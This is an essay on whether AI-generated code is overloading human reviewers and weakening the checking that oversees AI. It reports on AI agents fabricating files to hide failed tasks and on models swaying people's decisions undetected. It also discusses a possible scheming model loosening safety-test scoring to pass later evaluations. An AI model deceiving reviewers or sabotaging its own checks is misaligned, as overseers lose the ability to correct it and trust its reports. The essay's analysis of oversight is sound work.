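*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that each developer at Meta submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The changes that people put into the product also contained 105.9% more lines of code each. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code for colleagues to read. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

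Other companies report the same trend. DX, which studies developer productivity, found that the median pull request had grown by 64% (Houck, 2026, *What are code reviews even for?*). LeadDev, a media company for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if companies worry about the bottleneck.

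### Slower reviews at 655 firms

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), found that reviews became slower and produced more objections. If this load had made most companies approve without checking, the opposite should have happened. The study used records from Jellyfish, whose software lets employers track their engineering teams. The records cover proposed changes, reviews, calendars, assigned tasks and each firm's use of AI tools. The November version includes 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a developer's account of the revised paper.

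Chen and Stratton used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes at firms that adopted AI agents with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. For example, if reviews take 20 hours at two firms, and then 33 hours at the firm that adopts an agent and 22 at the other, they would attribute 11 of the 13 extra hours to the agent. This works only if review times at the two firms would have changed by the same amount without the agent. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The assumption would fail for a firm that hurried to adopt agents because it was about to launch a large product.

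Woodruff reports these estimates from the November version:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on reviewing | +43.4% |
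| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

The estimates may still change. The August version, with data up to March 2026, had ruled out a rise in finished tasks of more than 12%, a limit below the November estimate. But both versions show a much larger rise in code than in finished work. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, describes research that similarly found that developers with AI tools wrote far more code but did not release a matching amount of new software.

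These figures are strong evidence against a general shift to rubber-stamping. Earlier the same week, Woodruff had claimed in an essay that most teams responded to the increased volume of code by approving it without real review. He withdrew the claim after reading the new version.

### Time spent waiting and time spent checking

Longer reviews are not necessarily more careful. The time a change waits for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and nobody checks the change during that wait. The active review stage grew almost as much, but it presumably includes hours when the author was revising the code or the reviewer was doing something else.

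The estimate of review labour is a closer measure of the time people spent checking. It rose by 43.4%, while the estimated amount of code rose by 44%, so reviewers seem to have spent about as much time on each line as before. This comparison is crude because each estimate has its own margin of error. If it is roughly right, firms moved enough effort into reviewing to keep up with the volume of code, and the longer delays came mainly from queues and revisions.

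Reviewers also wrote more comments, and the August version reports that a larger share of changes needed revision. Worse code could explain both. A reviewer who catches half of all errors will make 50% more objections if the average change contains three errors instead of two.

The bug reports are more encouraging. Firms produced over a third more changes, and Chen and Stratton's model implies these were of lower quality, but developers' bug reports didn't increase significantly. Unless the extra errors have yet to surface, reviewers and tests together must have stopped a larger share of errors. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper measures bug reports but not failures in service.

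A firm could be losing its careful reviewers and still produce figures like these. In the earlier model of 100 reviewers, attrition lowers the catch rate only from 50% to 48.5% in the first year, and a 44% rise in code would hide a drop that small. The August version also found no significant change in the number of engineers, but replacing a careful reviewer with a quick one wouldn't change that number.

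### Quicker approval on GitHub

Evidence from GitHub repositories is less reassuring. Yu and colleagues followed 400 repeat reviewers, who made 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical pull request stayed about the same size. Approval rates for human-written changes fell in the same repositories over the same period.

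The rise in approvals followed each reviewer's own experience rather than the calendar. This counts against the explanation that the agents had improved, which would have justified approving more. Reviewers might instead have learned where agents tend to go wrong, and so needed fewer comments to deal with a change. Yu and colleagues think it more likely that reviewers got used to approving as their workload grew.

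*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) casts doubt on whether agents are responsible for laxer reviews. Awan compared 669 developers in 103 repositories, before and after agents arrived, with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development. The developers who worked with agents did not seem to be slacking in general, since they tested slightly more and wrote descriptions that were 76.8% longer.

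Awan's comparison group helps to rule out causes that affected everyone, but it may also hide part of the effect. Developers can submit AI-written code under their own names, so reviewers in the comparison repositories may have faced it too. Yu and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, since AI may have partly written some of the changes attributed to people. Undisclosed AI use does not fully reconcile the two studies, because Yu and colleagues found reviewers becoming stricter with people's changes, while Awan found reviewers becoming more lenient even where no agent was visibly in use.

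The setting may explain the contrast with Chen and Stratton's firms. Reviewers at those firms are employees, and 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Many of the GitHub reviewers are presumably volunteers who look at changes from strangers. Averaging the two settings could wrongly suggest that checking has stayed the same everywhere.

The GitHub evidence cannot show whether careful reviewers are filtered out, because Yu and colleagues studied only people who kept reviewing. Their result concerns how those people adapted. Someone who reviewed a few agents' changes carefully, found the work intolerable and stopped would not have been among the 400.

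### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had very heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The survey ran from 29 July to 21 August 2026 and drew 2,590 usable responses, though many people answered only some of the questions. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft.

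Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of the respondents who could compare, and easier for 22%. The survey also asked how often particular problems occurred, and whether people met them more or less often than before AI-assisted coding:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
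| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

About a third of these reviewers therefore knowingly fall short of their own standard at least half the time. The NASA engineers in Vaughan's account, by contrast, believed they were meeting the standard. People who know their reviews fall short might go back to thorough checking if they had more time, but they might also be the first to tire of the job. More than half said that reviewing drained them more than before, and one interviewee said that "a switch flipped" and they no longer had the patience to read every line.

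Reviewers used to check a change less rigorously if its author usually wrote code that worked, but that record is little help when they can't tell how involved the author was in the change. One interviewee now felt obliged to treat every change as if an intern had written it. Some authors passed review comments on to their AI agent and returned with its next attempt, so the reviewer ended up coaching the agent. In such a team, the careful reviewer does part of the author's job, and the author's output rises.

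In interviews, the people who review the most code complained of code authors who ignored their comments, repeated mistakes and wasted their time. In the survey of a random sample, however, more people said these problems had become rarer than more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with high review loads may meet such authors more often. If a team sends its hardest changes to its most trusted reviewers, the people it most needs to keep may have the worst job, and an average across all reviewers won't show it.

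AI review tools had not solved the problem of volume. Four in five respondents had used AI to review, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews both better and faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI rather than because AI adds to their load. Among those who answered questions about AI review, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate after relying on it.

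When asked which two measures had helped most, apart from AI review, 27% of respondents chose having developers review their own changes before submitting them. Another 26% chose more information about what the developer intended, and 19% chose better documentation of things that only experienced colleagues know. Newman and colleagues caution that these are opinions about what helped, not evidence that the measures let fewer errors through.

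The survey provides little evidence about who leaves. Newman and colleagues sampled people who had commented on code in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who had already resigned or stopped reviewing. Only about 9% of the people they emailed gave usable answers, so the responses may underrepresent the busiest reviewers or overrepresent the angriest.

### Changes that no person reviews

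Some companies now let software approve changes. Meta's system, RADAR, had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the product when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. RADAR first applies fixed rules, which exclude certain sensitive code. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model checks the code for signs of risk. A change that fails any of these tests goes to a person. Some changes that pass still get a human review after release, and others get none.

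RADAR's changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers undid them a third as often. But Meta gives RADAR the safest changes, so these figures don't show that software reviews better than people. In an example Adams and colleagues give of how the risk model can perform, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so each is about one-thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a change in the riskiest tenth. Sorting by risk alone can therefore account for much of the difference.

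Under such a system, reviewers have fewer but harder changes to read. This could help careful reviewers, who can spend their time on the changes that need it. It could also hurt them if the company has been ranking people by approvals and doesn't lower the target once the easy approvals are gone.

It is unclear how often changes skip human review elsewhere. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, but 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organizations that use both kinds of review, so the 47% is not the share of companies without human reviewers.

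Human review doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Reviews by that 11% add little to the automated tests, even if the changes are recorded as approved.

At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 15% of respondents said that changes they had wanted to review were merged without their review at least half the time. Slightly more respondents thought this had become common than thought it had become rare, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone else may have reviewed those changes, so the figure doesn't measure unreviewed code. It does show how a careful reviewer can lose influence while keeping their job, because a change's author can get approval from someone else first.

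A few companies have deliberately abolished human code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite a mid-sized company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI, after which AI review largely replaced human review. These changes take the work away from careful and quick reviewers alike, so they don't filter out the careful ones, though they may reduce checking.

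### What reviewing does for a career

Several interviewees thought their employer gave reviewing little credit. One mentioned an expectation "to merge 3 PRs a week", and Newman and colleagues report that such counts may weigh more in performance reviews. Another said that managers assumed AI could finish a job in 40 minutes and did not plan time for review. Only 27% of respondents had used management incentives or encouragement for review as a remedy, or seen others use them. These answers support the argument's premise that reviewing earns little credit, but they come from one company and are the reviewers' own impressions, not personnel records.

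Many companies also lack the data they would need to reward careful checking. In the LeadDev survey, 24% of respondents said their organizations tracked nothing about code review, 30% tracked how much AI their staff used, and 22% tracked the errors that reached the product. CodeRabbit says it counts the defects each of its engineers introduces, and requires human review for those who ship risky changes without requesting a review. This holds careless authors responsible for their defects, somewhat as Safelite did with its installers, but it doesn't identify the reviewers who would have caught those defects.

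Reviewing has become scarce, which is the strongest reason to doubt that companies will push careful reviewers out. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) calls it "the most leveraged skill in software right now". Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% if review keeps its present pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A company that believed those numbers would pay good reviewers well. They would also be hard to replace, because most reviews need someone who knows the code.

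Woodruff draws the opposite lesson from the simulation. A company can speed up approval by making changes smaller and tests better, or by raising the limit for automatic approval and setting targets for how soon reviewers must finish. Approval gets faster either way. Scarcity therefore makes reviewers more valuable to their employer, but it makes careful ones more valuable only if the employer can tell who they are. Failures seem to have made this clear at one company, where an engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written code had caused outages and that the company now requires a senior engineer to approve any such code.

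### Open-source maintainers

Maintainers of open-source projects decide which outside contributions to accept. Many are unpaid and can quit without losing a salary, so careful reviewers might leave these projects first, if they are leaving anywhere. Maintainers can also change the rules more freely than employees can. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, and OWASP, a software security organization. Both sets of guidelines require a person to review every proposed change.

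A rule like this gives careful maintainers the authority to insist on checking, but no more time to do it. Limiting AI-written contributions reduces the work, which may let careful people stay. However, it also turns away some useful code, and contributors can evade the limit by hiding their use of AI.

No known study has counted the maintainers who quit over AI-written contributions, or compared how often they caught errors with how often the maintainers who stayed did. A count would be hard to interpret, because volunteers have always left projects, and a tired maintainer may blame AI for a decision that had several causes.

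### The records that would settle it

Chen and Stratton measured firms, Adams and colleagues measured changes, and the surveys measured opinions. Yu and colleagues, and Awan, followed individuals but did not track their careers. To test the filtering argument, someone would have to follow the same reviewers for several years and record both how well they check and what happens to their careers.

Seeded errors would supply the first part. With 20 planted errors a year, a reviewer who catches 80% would almost never score below one who catches 20%. If the real gap were smaller, say 60% against 40%, splitting reviewers by whether they caught half the errors would misclassify nearly one in five, so the researchers would need to plant more. They would also have to plant the errors in ordinary work and keep the results from managers during the study. Otherwise the company might start promoting people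 for their scores, which would alter the promotion patterns the study was meant to measure.

The second part is each person's ratings, pay, promotions, share of the reviews and date of departure, with the reason for leaving and the next job where possible. The records should show who chose the reviewer for each change, since authors may avoid reviewers who object. They should also include recruits' catch rates from the start. With all this, a researcher could use the Price equation to separate selection, adaptation and hiring.

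If 25% of careful reviewers and 15% of quick ones left each year, a study would need about 250 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the rates were 11% and 9%, it would need about 3,500 of each. Newman and colleagues drew 50,000 recent commenters from one company's records, so a large employer could run a study of either size.

Even a clear difference would not show the cause, because careful people might resign for reasons unrelated to their carefulness. A company could learn more by introducing a new output target in randomly chosen teams a year before the others. If careful reviewers then left those teams at a higher rate than they left the others, the target would be the likely reason.

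Researchers could start with a rougher study of existing records. Jellyfish's data cover both personnel and reviews, so researchers could trace each later bug fix to the faulty change and the person who approved it, then check whether reviewers who approved fewer faulty changes stayed longer. They would have to compare people who review the same part of the code, because the best reviewers may get the riskiest changes. On GitHub, anyone could test whether reviewers whose requests often lead authors to fix real errors stop reviewing sooner. Counting all requests for changes would be a poor measure of carefulness.

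## Consequences for the oversight of more capable AI

Nobody has run such a study yet, and companies are giving AI systems more responsibility in the meantime. If careful checkers are disappearing, better AI might make the loss matter less because it makes fewer mistakes. But it could also make the loss matter more, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, and each may do more damage when people trust the AI with more. A company that has lost its careful checkers may need years to replace them, while safety claims and laws are still written as if it had them.

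### Fewer errors, but harder ones

As errors become rarer and subtler, managers find it harder to tell careful checkers from quick ones. Weak checking may itself make errors subtler, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions, including their approvals. When a tired reviewer approves a plan because the summary reads well, the developer counts the approval as a success. The next version then gets better at writing confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, although nobody intended this.

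A made-up example shows how much the reviewers could matter. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in every 10,000 outputs. Quick reviewers catch 50% of the obvious errors and 5% of the subtle ones, while careful reviewers catch 90% and 70%. Each round of training removes the share of each kind of error that the reviewers caught.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of all errors that these reviewers now catch |
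|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, quick reviewers | 100 | 100 | 28% |
| After three rounds with quick reviewers | 12.5 | 86 | 11% |
| Before training, careful reviewers | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| After three rounds with careful reviewers | 0.1 | 2.7 | 71% |

With quick reviewers, errors fall by half, but the number caught falls by four-fifths, from 55 to about 11, so the model looks better than it is.

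In real training, developers also learn from automated tests and from errors that surface later, and a model that learns to avoid obvious errors may make fewer subtle ones too. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it. But they cite research in which AI agents that could not complete a task hid the failure, for instance by fabricating files. An agent that can predict what a reviewer won't open can leave the problem there, and this is easy to predict when the reviewer reads only the summary.

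People might learn to handle these errors, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize in the middle of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The GitHub reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed adjusted to agents by approving more.

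### What a missed error can cost

An AI agent can make fewer errors and still do more damage. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the company responds by letting it make changes that do twenty times as much harm when they go wrong, the expected damage per change doubles.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could gradually stop understanding its own software. A team first uses AI for low-risk jobs such as writing documentation. The work is good, so the team gives the AI more freedom and reviews it less, until the AI writes most of the software and nobody fully understands it. Barrett and colleagues consider this highly plausible unless companies actively resist it, even if the AI has no hidden aims.

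They were reviewing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of its argument was that ordinary workplace oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as good at concealment as the best humans.

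Barrett and colleagues found cases in which people did enormous damage without concealing anything. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, a single change got past the ordinary controls.

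CrowdStrike is a better counterexample than Knight Capital. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion or at least a hundred deaths. Knight Capital lost less than half that much money, while the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both cases show that one approved mistake can do great damage, but not how often missed errors do, because Barrett and colleagues chose them for their outcomes.

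Some missed errors also make later errors harder to catch. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind uses AI to help build the systems that test and monitor AI. An AI-written change might slightly loosen the scoring of a safety test and get through review because it looks routine. Months later, a more capable model could pass the test when it should have failed. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. They have a deliberately deceptive model in mind, though an honest mistake in the same place could do the same damage.

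### How long it takes to rebuild

Suppose a company with 100 reviewers discovers that only 20 are still careful. It changes its targets so that careful and quick reviewers leave at the same rate, 15% a year, and it hires four careful people for every quick one. It needs between four and five years to get back to 50 careful reviewers. If only half of its recruits are careful, it will have about 35 by then. An AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

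This calculation assumes that quick reviewers never become careful, but much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Patent examiners granted more patents when the office gave them less time, and emissions inspectors quickly took on the habits of each garage they worked in. If most quick reviewers are capable people under pressure, a company could restore much of its checking within weeks by giving them more time. The claim that careful checking takes years to rebuild is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

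The claim is more convincing where people have lost the skill of checking AI output, or never had it because they learned the job with AI assistance. A manager can change a target in a day, but teaching someone to debug a payment system takes much longer. Hiring experienced people may not help much because they won't know the company's code, and if competitors have made the same mistake, there will be few careful reviewers to hire.

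### Safety claims and laws that assume careful checkers

DeepMind's safety case relied on human oversight but did not explain how that oversight worked. Barrett and colleagues could not find out who reviewed the AI's work, what those people could block, or how quickly they could intervene. They doubt that companies will add enough reviewers to keep up with AI output, and they expect people to check less as they come to trust it. In DeepMind's own tests, AI models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

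This criticism has limits. DeepMind had itself listed several of the weaknesses, and it is unclear whether the company relied on the safety case when it released the model or meant it as research. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and deliberately looked for reasons the model might not be safe to deploy. They identified what DeepMind had left unproved but did not test its reviewers, so their paper is not evidence that those reviewers are careless or that the careful ones are leaving.

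If careful reviewers leave, a safety case can become false without any change to its documents. Suppose a company plants errors in AI output in January and finds that its reviewers catch 80% of them. Half of the reviewers then leave, and their replacements catch 20%. By December the reviewers catch only 50%, but the figure in the safety case is still 80%.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers reassess a safety case after certain events, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a change in how people use the system. Their examples don't include a change in the people who oversee the AI, though it would be a sensible addition. They also point out that safety-critical industries require evidence that safety staff are competent, and that AI developers have no comparable framework.

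The EU's AI Act also depends on capable overseers. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

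Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

As of December 2026, neither set of duties applies. They were postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Neither article explicitly requires an organization to measure how many errors its overseers catch, or forbids ranking them by speed. A regulator could still argue that an overseer with two minutes per case lacks the necessary support. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. The Act also leaves out much of the checking discussed here. It would cover the bank's software for assessing loan applicants, but probably not the coding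 agent that changed how the bank rounds interest.

### People leaving AI companies

Companies that build the most capable models depend partly on their own staff to object when a model is unsafe. In the autumn of 2026, several employees resigned and publicly explained why.

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon's job was to build models rather than approve them. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which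 a model learns from vast amounts of data.

David Robinson's job was closer to checking. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) says he led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years, and on 3 October he argued in The Atlantic that the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. It had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported connection to Robinson's departure.

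On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". If they followed his advice, they would deliberately cause selective attrition. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers put safety first. If half of them and 10% of the others leave in a year, and the company hires replacements who resemble the people who stayed, the share who put safety first falls from 20% to 12%.

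Bengio's history suggests why the company might lose less than this. He writes that for years he played down the dangers because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. If staying has the same effect on others, some cautious employees will stop objecting even if they never resign.

People who leave can also put pressure on companies from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. METR's evaluators don't need promotions from the companies whose models they test. But outsiders may have less access. Barrett and colleagues had to build their own model of DeepMind's system because the company had published so little about it.

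Coxon's resignation seems to have encouraged others to speak, although Hirschman warned that exit can weaken voice. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI act as intended, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping an AI much smarter than humans aligned, though he believed it was trying its best. Others had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) observes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff who remained at the company endorsed the warning.

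Many cautious people evidently still work at Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

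The report is evidence against the idea that only incautious people stay, but it doesn't show whether employees' fears change what the companies release. A company could keep all its worried employees and overrule them.

A few well-known resignations can't show whether AI companies are filtering out cautious people. If a company has 1,000 unusually cautious employees and 10% of all its employees leave each year, about 100 of the cautious ones would leave even if caution had no effect on who left. Public resignations are also a skewed sample, because someone who quits out of impatience with safety rules has less reason to publish an essay about leaving.

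### Whether AI can do the checking

The main objection to worrying about losing careful people is that companies may soon be able to check AI output without them. An AI checker has no career to protect and doesn't get tired, and a company can run as many copies as it can afford.

AI reviewers already compare well with many human reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers were correct 92.3% of the time, six to ten percentage points more often than those from the three AI reviewers. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues. On a combined measure of quality, all three scored higher than the lowest-rated human reviewers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored higher than the top-rated ones. Developers have since released stronger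 models.

People and AI may also find different errors. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 graduate students' data-analysis projects and found little overlap in the problems they detected. A company that replaces a careful person with an AI checker could therefore miss errors that only people notice, though it will probably catch more errors if the person it replaces was careless.

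Human review can make good work worse. A trial by the Yale economist Ali Merali has become known as evidence of this. Fuqua (2026) writes in *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* that stronger models produce better work "until a human reviewer is added".

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) asked more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to complete professional tasks, unaided or with one of 13 AI models. Experts graded the results out of seven. On analytical tasks, unaided people averaged about 3.5. Models working alone scored about half a point higher for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6. People who used a model averaged about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong.

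Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' work and degraded the strongest models' work. However, the participants did the tasks themselves with help from a chatbot, rather than reviewing finished answers. Some may never have seen an answer as good as the one the model produced alone, in which case they did not degrade it. Merali also did not detect an effect of the model's strength, but that does not show there was none. The trial suggests that people can waste a strong model's abilities, but it does not measure how many errors a careful checker would catch.

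A reviewer can still do more harm than good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and the reviewer corrects five of them but spoils 2% of the sound outputs, or about 20. The review is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a spoiled output. As AI improves, more reviewers will do net harm, including some careful ones.

Mitchell and colleagues consider a more radical objection, that developers will eventually align AI with human wishes so well that nobody needs to oversee it. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences won't achieve it if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. Developers can train on AI judgments instead, which avoids the problem of human raters getting tired, but then somebody has to check whether the AI's judgments are right.

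### Who controls the automated checkers

An AI checker has no career, but career concerns can still affect it through the manager who sets it up. Suppose the bank uses a checker with a d′ of 2 that catches 64% of flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Programmers complain about the delays, so the manager makes it require more evidence before objecting, until it flags only 1% of sound changes. It then catches only 37% of flawed changes, although its ability to distinguish them from sound ones hasn't changed. The complaints stop immediately, but the additional flaws it misses may take months to surface.

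The bank could also filter out thorough AI checkers. If it tries several and keeps the one that delays the fewest changes, it may choose the one that misses the most errors. Using several copies of the same checker adds little protection, because they tend to miss the same errors. Somebody has to test the checkers on known errors and resist lowering the standard when a release is late.

If a bank automates its checking and needs only five people to choose and test the automated checkers, it can select, pay and supervise those five people better than it could a hundred reviewers. But a careless decision by any of them could affect every change the bank makes.

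Proof checkers leave less room for this kind of adjustment. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical proofs. Lean's small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and the earlier steps. It has no setting that makes it more lenient, and a fluent summary doesn't affect the result. A mathematician can rely on a proof of many thousands of lines without reading them, and programmers can use the same method to prove that software has a particular property.

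Someone still has to state the property exactly, which isn't possible for every decision. Lean can't establish whether a patient needs another week in a nursing facility. Where people can state exactly what they want, a reviewer may have to read only ten lines instead of a whole program. Those ten lines need careful reading, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement but can't check that the statement describes what people wanted.

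Suppose the bank's agent proves in Lean that its new code rounds interest to the nearest penny for every positive balance. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover overdrawn accounts, and the bank may have promised customers that it would round in their favour. The reviewer who spent fifty minutes on the original change tested a negative balance, so she would probably notice the word "positive". Her colleague would see that Lean had accepted the proof and approve the change in one minute.

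## Ways to keep careful checkers, and how well they work

Giving the fifty-minute reviewer a pay rise would do little to improve the bank's checking if programmers could still send their changes to her one-minute colleague. A remedy has to address the reason careful checkers lose out, and some remedies have been tested much better than others.

### Change who chooses and pays the checker

Strict checkers lose work when people can choose who checks them. The best evidence that an organization can fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants must submit an environmental audit every year. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Some could reportedly buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it costs to take the readings, so some auditors were probably making the readings up. The regulator could ban auditors who filed false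 reports, but its reviews were mostly a formality.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

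Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by 80%. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from firms adapting. An organization that fears its checkers have become careless may therefore not need to replace them. The experiment lasted only two years and did not test whether honest auditors stay in business longer.

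Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a plant could bribe an auditor regardless of the official fee. The main problem in Gujarat was dishonesty, so a reviewer who is merely tired may respond differently to these changes.

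The bank could also assign reviewers at random, at little expense. In the earlier example, the catch rate fell from 50% to 32% because authors avoided reviewers who objected, and random assignment would bring it back to 50%. The bank would have to choose from people who know the code, or it would replace lenient reviewers with ones who don't understand what they're reviewing. Random assignment would also remove only the authors' influence, not pressure from the employer like the pressure Debby Day faced at Cigna.

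### Seeded errors and second reviews

An employer has to measure careful checking before it can reward it. Airports have done this for years by seeding X-ray images with fake threats. Software inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them, and records whether the security screener reports the threat. It then immediately tells the screener that the threat was fake, and the screener examines the bag again without it. People tend to miss rare targets, and real bombs are very rare, so the fake ones may also counteract this tendency by giving screeners something to find.

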